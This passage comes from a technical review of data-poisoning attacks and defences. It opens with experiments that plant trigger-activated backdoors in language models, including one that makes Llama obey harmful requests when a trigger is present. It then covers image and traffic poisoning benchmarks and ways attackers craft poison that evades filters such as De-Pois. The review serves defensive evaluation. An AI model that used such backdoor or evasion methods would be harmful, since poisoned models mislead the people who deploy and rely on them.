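Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments. They continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger would make it switch from English to German, and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model saw. The same was true when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor, so a simulation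 should also include a test after any later training the real system would receive.

This seems to conflict with the availability experiments, where a fixed amount of poison does less harm as clean data increases. The difference probably comes from the trigger. A network learns what birds look like from clean pictures of birds, which counteracts the poison, but clean text rarely contains the trigger phrase, so training on it does little to weaken the association. Researchers should therefore report the number of poisoned examples as well as the poison fraction for a backdoor.

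The researchers also tested phrases that resembled the trigger, to check that the model responded only to the real one. This control is also useful for image and traffic backdoors. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

### Designed attacks also fail under changed conditions

An attack designed for poisoning can still be unrealistic. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) re-created four attacks under conditions close to the original experiments, then ran them in a common benchmark. There, the attacker could alter 500 training images, or 1%, by up to 8/255, and the victim models trained from random weights. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10.

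| Attack | Original conditions | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 1.33% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 0.67% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 1.00% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 2.67% |
| Gradient matching | not re-created | 26.0% |

Feature collision alters a training image until a network's internal features for it match those of the target, and convex polytope surrounds the target's features with those of several poison images. The hidden-trigger attack alters a training image until its features match those of a picture that carries the trigger. These three attacks were designed for victims who adapt a pretrained network, so training from scratch is an unfair test of them. But in the benchmark's fine-tuning test they succeeded only 10% to 33% of the time, even though the attacker had the exact pretrained network the victim used.

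The clean-label backdoor is the attack that uses PGD. Its score fell from 86% to 1%, but several conditions changed, including the victim's architecture and the budget, which fell from 16/255 to 8/255, so the scores don't show which change mattered most.

For other attacks, Schwarzschild and colleagues changed the conditions one at a time. Adding data augmentation and switching the training algorithm to SGD cut the success rate of feature collision to 51% and that of convex polytope to about 19%. Flipping the target photograph left to right cut feature collision's success rate to 7%, which matters for an attacker who wants to hide a physical object that cameras will see from different angles. Even with the poison fraction fixed at 1%, success rates varied with the size of the dataset but did not consistently rise or fall as it grew.

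Some of these weaknesses have remedies. On the same benchmark, Geiping and colleagues' poison succeeded against VGG11 in 8% of trials when they crafted it on a single ResNet-18. Crafting it on six models of three types, including VGG11, raised the success rate to 35%.

Comparing PGD with a designed attack is fair only if both use the same victim model, budget, augmentation and dataset. Running the designed attack alongside PGD also helps to interpret a failure. If a designed attack such as gradient matching succeeds and PGD doesn't, the simulation is too weak for that goal. If both fail, the victim may be hard to poison under those conditions, or the code may contain a mistake.

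### What to measure for each goal

| Attacker's goal | What to measure | How far FGSM or PGD represents it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower accuracy, with all or nearly all of the data or of one class altered | Clean accuracy, overall and for each class | Well, if PGD takes many steps; FGSM is weaker, and neither covers loss-lowering perturbations |
| Lower accuracy, with a small share altered | Clean accuracy, compared with a victim trained without the altered examples | Poorly; designed attacks do much more harm |
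| One chosen mistake | How often new victims give the attacker's answer, over many targets | Not at all |
| Backdoor in an image or traffic classifier | Success with the trigger on poisoned and clean models, and clean accuracy | Not by themselves; PGD can be one ingredient of a clean-label attack |
| Weakness to later evasion | Clean accuracy, and accuracy under the same evasion attack on poisoned and clean models | Partly, as a side effect of PGD poison |
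| Backdoor in a language model | Output with the trigger, without it and with similar phrases | Not at all |

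## Testing defences against simulated poison

Testing a defence requires poisoned data, which FGSM and PGD can generate with little compute. How much the test shows depends on the defence. A filter removes suspicious examples before training, while robust training keeps every example but changes the training procedure to reduce the poison's effect. Either can do well on gradient-sign poison for reasons that don't apply to other kinds.

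### Filters that learn the marks of PGD

PGD changes many of an image's pixels by the maximum the budget allows, which leaves a fine pattern that ordinary photographs lack. A detector trained on PGD images, like Gupta and Passerone's, can score perfectly by recognising that pattern. It could then miss harmful poison made by another method.

Testing the detector on other gradient-sign attacks is a weak check of how well it generalises. In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), a detector trained on FGSM images had an average F1 score of 99.25% on other gradient-based attacks, including PGD, but 84.39% on TIPIM, which the researchers class as a physical perturbation. Detection can also transfer poorly between closely related attacks. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), detectors trained on iterative attacks recognised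 FGSM images well, but detectors trained on FGSM images did not recognise iterative attacks well.

Detection also depends on the size of the perturbation, ε. In the same 2017 experiments, a detector trained at a large ε did poorly at a small one, while one trained at a small ε worked reasonably well at larger ones. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) compares several detectors on PGD images, and two of them show how much the results can vary.

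| Images tested | Detector trained on PGD images | Another detector |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, up to 16/255 per feature | 93.24% flagged | 0.2% flagged |
| PGD, up to 8/255 per feature | 57.06% flagged | 8.2% flagged |
| PGD, Euclidean length up to 0.5 | 13.72% flagged | 45.36% flagged |
| Clean images | 6.56% flagged | 5.07% flagged |

The first detector flags images whose statistics differ from those of natural photographs, and it misses more poisoned images as the perturbation shrinks. The second detector misses more as the perturbation grows, so a test needs perturbation budgets both smaller and larger than the one the designers used.

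Poison with a smaller budget can still do severe damage. At 4/255, Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted perturbations left a ResNet-18 with 23.79% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they reduced accuracy from 66.56% to 3.57%.

A detector's accuracy can also depend on a threshold that a defender can't choose without already having examples of the attack. *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* (2021) describes a detector, trained on FGSM images, that would have been over 99% accurate in one PGD test if its threshold had been 0.001 instead of 0.5.

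Detecting PGD poison also does little to protect a model. If the attacker perturbs every image, a perfect filter leaves nothing to train on. If the attacker perturbs only some, removing them usually makes little difference, as the earlier experiments with mixed data showed. To show that a filter prevents harm, researchers need to test it on poison that does harm in small amounts, such as poison made by gradient matching or for a backdoor attack.

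Modest error rates become serious when only a small share of the training data is poisoned. Suppose an attacker has poisoned 500 of 50,000 training images, and a filter performs as the first detector in the table does at 8/255. It catches 285 of them but also removes about 3,250 clean images, and 215 poisoned images stay in the set. Turner and colleagues' backdoor often worked with only 75 poisoned images. A test set in which half the images are perturbed, as in Gupta and Passerone's experiments, does not show this problem.

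### De-Pois and an attacker who knew about it

An attacker who knows which features a detector uses can make poison that lacks them. *TraceGuard* (2026) cites several attacks that did so and remained effective.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *De-Pois*, set out to build a filter that would work against any poisoning attack. The defender starts with some trusted clean data, equal to 20% of the training set in the main experiments. A generative adversarial network learns to produce similar examples, until the trusted and synthetic data together are as large as the training set. A second network of this type trains on the enlarged set, and its discriminator becomes a "critic" that gives each example a score. If the scores on the enlarged set have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the filter rejects every example that scores below

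μ − 1.96σ

On CIFAR-10, μ was −0.573 and σ was 0.211, which put the threshold at −0.986. If the scores of clean examples follow a normal distribution, the filter wrongly rejects about 2.5% of them.

Chen and colleagues tested De-Pois on four kinds of poisoning, including label flipping and a clean-label targeted attack. De-Pois's accuracy and F1 score averaged above 0.9. They also tried an attack that, like De-Pois, uses a generative network. But none of these attacks used the critic to make the poison.

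In *Breaking the De-Pois Poisoning Defense*, Anani, Ghanem and Abdel Khaliq (2022) gave the attacker that advantage. On MNIST digits, they combined an FGSM step against the critic with one against the classifier it protects. The attacker had both models in the white-box tests, but in the black-box tests saw only their outputs and trained imitation models to get gradients. The table gives the results at ε = 0.7.

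| Attacker's access and target | Perturbed images the critic rejected | Images rejected or still classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, classifier only | 35.24% | 35.64% |
| White-box, critic and classifier | 20.77% | 20.77% |
| Black-box, classifier only | 31.73% | 33.83% |
| Black-box, critic and classifier | 21.19% | 27.14% |

In the strongest attack, the two figures are the same, so the classifier got every image that passed the critic wrong. (Anani and colleagues' discussion puts the black-box result at about 40%, but their tabulated figure is 27.14%.)

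Knowledge of the critic explains only part of the failure. Attackers who ignored the critic still got about two-thirds of their images past it, so De-Pois was already weak against FGSM at this budget. The budget is also large enough for a person to notice the change, since adding 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 turns a black pixel light grey. At smaller budgets, the black-box attacker did better by ignoring the critic, but the white-box attacker gained from taking it into account and pushed the combined score below 40% at ε = 0.3.

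Anani and colleagues showed that such images can get through the filter, but they did not show that the images would damage a model trained on them, because they never retrained the classifier. They also did not report what fraction of clean images the filter rejected at the same threshold.

*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) tests a different attack and includes the missing step, retraining malware detectors on poisoned data after applying existing defences. The poison consisted of working program files that resembled normal ones. For most combinations of detector and defence, the attack succeeded nearly as often as it did with no defence.

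### Why robust training limits small perturbations

A defence that never tries to recognise poison avoids the contest between detector and attacker. Tao and colleagues give a short argument that adversarial training is such a defence. Let x be a clean image, x′ its poisoned copy and y the label they share. If the attacker moved no feature by more than ε, then x lies within ε of x′. Adversarial training searches for the highest loss within that distance of x′, and the clean image is one of the candidates. Therefore

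L(θ, x, y) ≤ the maximum, over permitted δ, of L(θ, x′ + δ, y)

Averaging over the data shows that the loss on clean data cannot exceed the adversarial loss on the poisoned data, so a victim who makes the adversarial loss small also makes the clean loss small. The proof holds for any classifier and any way of choosing the perturbations, which testing a list of attacks could not establish.

Their experimental results are consistent with the proof. The table shows a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker and defender each have a perturbation budget of 8/255.

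| Training data | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.62% | 94.26% | 85.18% |
| Perturbed towards a wrong class | 15.70% | 17.32% | 84.18% |
| Perturbed to lower the loss | 61.35% | 63.36% | 86.74% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.12% | 27.56% | 84.57% |

Random noise within the same budget helps little, so searching for the worst perturbation matters. The first row shows how much accuracy the defence loses when the training data isn't poisoned. This loss can be much larger on harder datasets. Fowl and colleagues cite a drop from 76.13% to 47.91% for a ResNet-50 on clean ImageNet.

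The small classifier from the earlier worked example shows why accuracy is lost. At ε = 0.2, its poisoned class means are 0.3 for the strong feature and −0.1 for each of the 100 weak ones. Suppose the victim chooses the weights that make the fewest errors after a worst-case shift of 0.2 in every feature. For data of this kind, the best weights are the class means moved 0.2 closer to zero, or zero for any mean already within 0.2 of it. The strong feature therefore gets a weight of 0.1, and the weak ones get zero. Accuracy on clean data is Φ(0.5), or 69.1%, compared with 20.8% after ordinary training on the same poisoned data.

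Robust training on clean data also gives 69.1%, while ordinary training gives 86.8%. The defence removes the weak features, which carry most of the useful information, whether or not anyone has tampered with them. At ε = 0.05, the defence does far more harm than the attack. Ordinary training on the poisoned data gives 85.9%, but robust training with the same budget again discards every weak feature and gives 69.1%.

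The proof requires the defender's budget to be at least as large as the attacker's, which the defender rarely knows. In practice, a smaller budget may work better. Tao and colleagues tried different defender budgets in tests that limited the Euclidean length of the perturbations. The best budget was about 0.4 against poison patterns computed once per class, 0.25 against perturbations computed for each image and 0.1 against random patterns.

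### Where the distance argument stops

The inequality has the same label on both sides, so it doesn't cover an attacker who changes labels. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, tested adversarial training against flipped labels on 2,000 synthetic points in two classes. With clean labels, an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one both reached about 96% accuracy. With 20% of the labels flipped, the adversarially trained network ended at 85.3% and the ordinary one at 78.7%, but with 25% flipped they ended at 65.5% and 64.7%. Adversarial training therefore sometimes helps but can't be relied on. The paper's proposed method, which flips influential labels during training instead of perturbing inputs, reached 76.8% at the 25% level.

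The proof also does not cover perturbations larger than the defender's budget. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) describes poison of up to 32/255 designed to work despite adversarial training. Models trained on it with two variants of the defence had a clean accuracy of about 56% and classified less than 2% of images correctly under a PGD attack at test time.

Poison within the budget can also do harm. In *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) set both budgets to 8/255 and still lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by 13.31 points. They compare this drop to discarding 83% of the training data. Their perturbations make images from different classes share features. In one version, according to *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025), the attacker moves each image's internal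 features towards the centre of the nearest other class. The drop in accuracy is consistent with Tao and colleagues' proof, which shows that the clean loss is no greater than the adversarial loss on the poisoned data but doesn't guarantee that training can make the adversarial loss small.

The accuracy of adversarial training on poisoned data should be compared with its accuracy on clean data. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that adversarial training on its poison reaches 74.5% accuracy, 21.5 percentage points below training on the original data. That implies a baseline of 96%, apparently from ordinary training. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy even on clean data, so some of the gap is not due to the poison. Measuring how much would require adversarially training a model on the clean data.

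The proof doesn't cover backdoors, even when the attacker stays within the budget in the training data. It concerns clean test images, on which a backdoored model does well anyway, and a trigger such as a white square changes a few pixels by far more than 8/255. Tao and colleagues cite experiments in which adversarial training made backdoors stronger. Gao (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, notes that few earlier attempts to stop backdoors with adversarial training had succeeded. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, adapted the method to train against newly generated poison instead of evasion attacks, and reported that it worked against several poisoning attacks on image classifiers.

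### FortiNIDS and the importance of the baseline

In *FortiNIDS*, Alajaji (2025) tested defences for systems that detect denial-of-service traffic. The paper is about poisoning, but its FGSM and PGD experiments on neural networks altered only the test inputs, so they measure evasion. At ε = 0.1, FGSM lowered accuracy from 98.40% to 85.70%, and PGD to 79.20%.

Alajaji poisoned training data for two tree-based detectors, a random forest and a gradient-boosting model, without using gradients. Label poisoning relabelled 30% of the harmless records as "malicious". Random poisoning added noise and shifted features in half of the training records, and flipped up to 90% of labels. Adversarial training then retrained the detectors in three rounds on a mixture of clean and adversarial samples.

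After label poisoning, adversarial training raised gradient boosting from 87.7% to 96.4% but failed to restore the random forest, which was raising false alarms on over 70% of harmless traffic. Alajaji attributes the failure to retraining on wrong labels, which reinforces them. That is reasonable, but it would apply equally to gradient boosting. If the clean samples in the retraining mixture had their correct labels, they could have diluted the poison without help from the adversarial samples. Retraining on the clean samples alone would test this.

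The size of the gain is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, label poisoning lowers gradient boosting's accuracy only from 97.80% to 96.60%. If 96.60% is the right starting point, a final accuracy of 96.4% is no improvement. The random forest's figures are also inconsistent, with a false alarm rate above 20% in one place and above 70% in another.

Alajaji also tested Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), a filter that drops a training example if including it lowers validation accuracy by more than a set amount, here 1%. RONI cut the random forest's false-alarm rate after label poisoning from 71.8% to under 7%. The code probably tested records in groups, because one record among 29,600 would almost never change accuracy by 1%, and retraining once per record would take much longer than the 4.2 minutes that RONI added. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to know this detail. Because RONI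 removes only examples that lower accuracy, it is unlikely to catch a backdoor that leaves accuracy unchanged.

### Gradient shaping

In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020), Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues looked for what different poisoning attacks have in common. They found that poisoned examples tend to produce larger gradients than clean ones, and that these gradients often point in a different direction. They use "gradient shaping" for any defence that reduces these differences during training.

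They tested the idea with DP-SGD, a training algorithm designed to protect the privacy of training data. It shortens each example's gradient gᵢ to at most a chosen length C,

gᵢ × min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖)

and adds random noise. However extreme a poisoned example is, it can then contribute no more than C to an update before the noise.

Whether clipping helped depended on the attack. When Hong and colleagues added randomly mislabelled examples equal to 40% of the clean data, a logistic-regression model lost 2.8% of its accuracy with ordinary training and 1.1% with clipping. Against a stronger attack that added thousands of copies of three images, clipping failed and in one setting increased the accuracy loss from 17.8% to 21.7%.

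With a single poisoned image, the targeted attacks succeeded against a CIFAR-10 network in 50% of trials. Clipping and noise reduced this to about 21%, but the network lost 15% of its accuracy. Clipping limits each example separately, so several poisoned examples together can still move the weights. On a dataset of shopping records, attackers who could add several examples still succeeded more than 94% of the time despite clipping, though they needed 5.43 examples on average instead of 1.08. Adding enough noise reduced their success rate to about 7%, but the model lost three-quarters of its accuracy.

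Hong and colleagues did not test gradient-sign poison. When Fowl and colleagues tried DP-SGD on their fully perturbed CIFAR-10 images, the victim model reached only 24.61% accuracy. DP-SGD's gradient clipping can stop a few examples from outweighing the rest, but that dataset had no clean examples to protect.

Attackers can also plan for the defence. In work on gradient matching, Geiping and colleagues found that an attacker who knew the noise level could counter DP-SGD fairly well by adding the same clipping and noise while making the poison. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) explains that clipping weakens many standard attacks because they rely on large gradients. An attacker who expects clipping aims instead for gradients that are easy to distinguish from clean ones, and the paper presents a backdoor designed on this principle.

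### The minimum evidence for a defence

A reader has reason to trust a claimed defence if the researchers have done the following.

1. They train new victims with and without the defence and score them on clean data, adding trigger or target tests where the attack calls for them. A detection rate doesn't show how much harm the defence prevents.
2. They also run the defence on clean data. Otherwise, a reader can't separate the damage done by the poison from the cost of the defence.
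3. They include a simple control. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) compares filters with the random removal of 10% of the samples, which shows whether choosing the samples carefully achieves anything. For robust training, random noise within the same budget is a comparable control.
4. They use at least one attack designed for the attacker's goal and show that it succeeds against an undefended victim. A defence can't prove its worth against poison that does nothing, and a filter may have learned only the marks of PGD.
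5. They test perturbation budgets above and below the one they used to develop the defence, because detectors can fail in either direction and an attacker won't keep to the defender's ε.
6. They let an attacker who knows the defence craft poison against it, then retrain the victim. *Phantom Transfer* also gives the defender full knowledge of the attack in one setting. Poison that survives even then is a more serious threat than poison that only surprises an unprepared defender.
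7. For a filter, they report how many clean examples it rejects and how many poisoned ones it misses at a realistic poison fraction. A few dozen missed images can be enough for a backdoor.
8. They report accuracy for each class and the spread over several training runs. An average can hide the loss of one class, and a single run can make chance look like protection.
9. They state how much trusted clean data the defence needs and compare it with training on that data alone. De-Pois used 20% in its main experiments, and Fowl and colleagues reached 87.90% on CIFAR-10 by training on a clean 20% without any filter.
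10. They give the perturbation budget and its scale, the number of steps, the crafting model, the source of the labels, the poison fraction and the detection threshold, along with how they chose that threshold. Without these details, another team can't tell whether a different result contradicts the first one or comes from a different attack.
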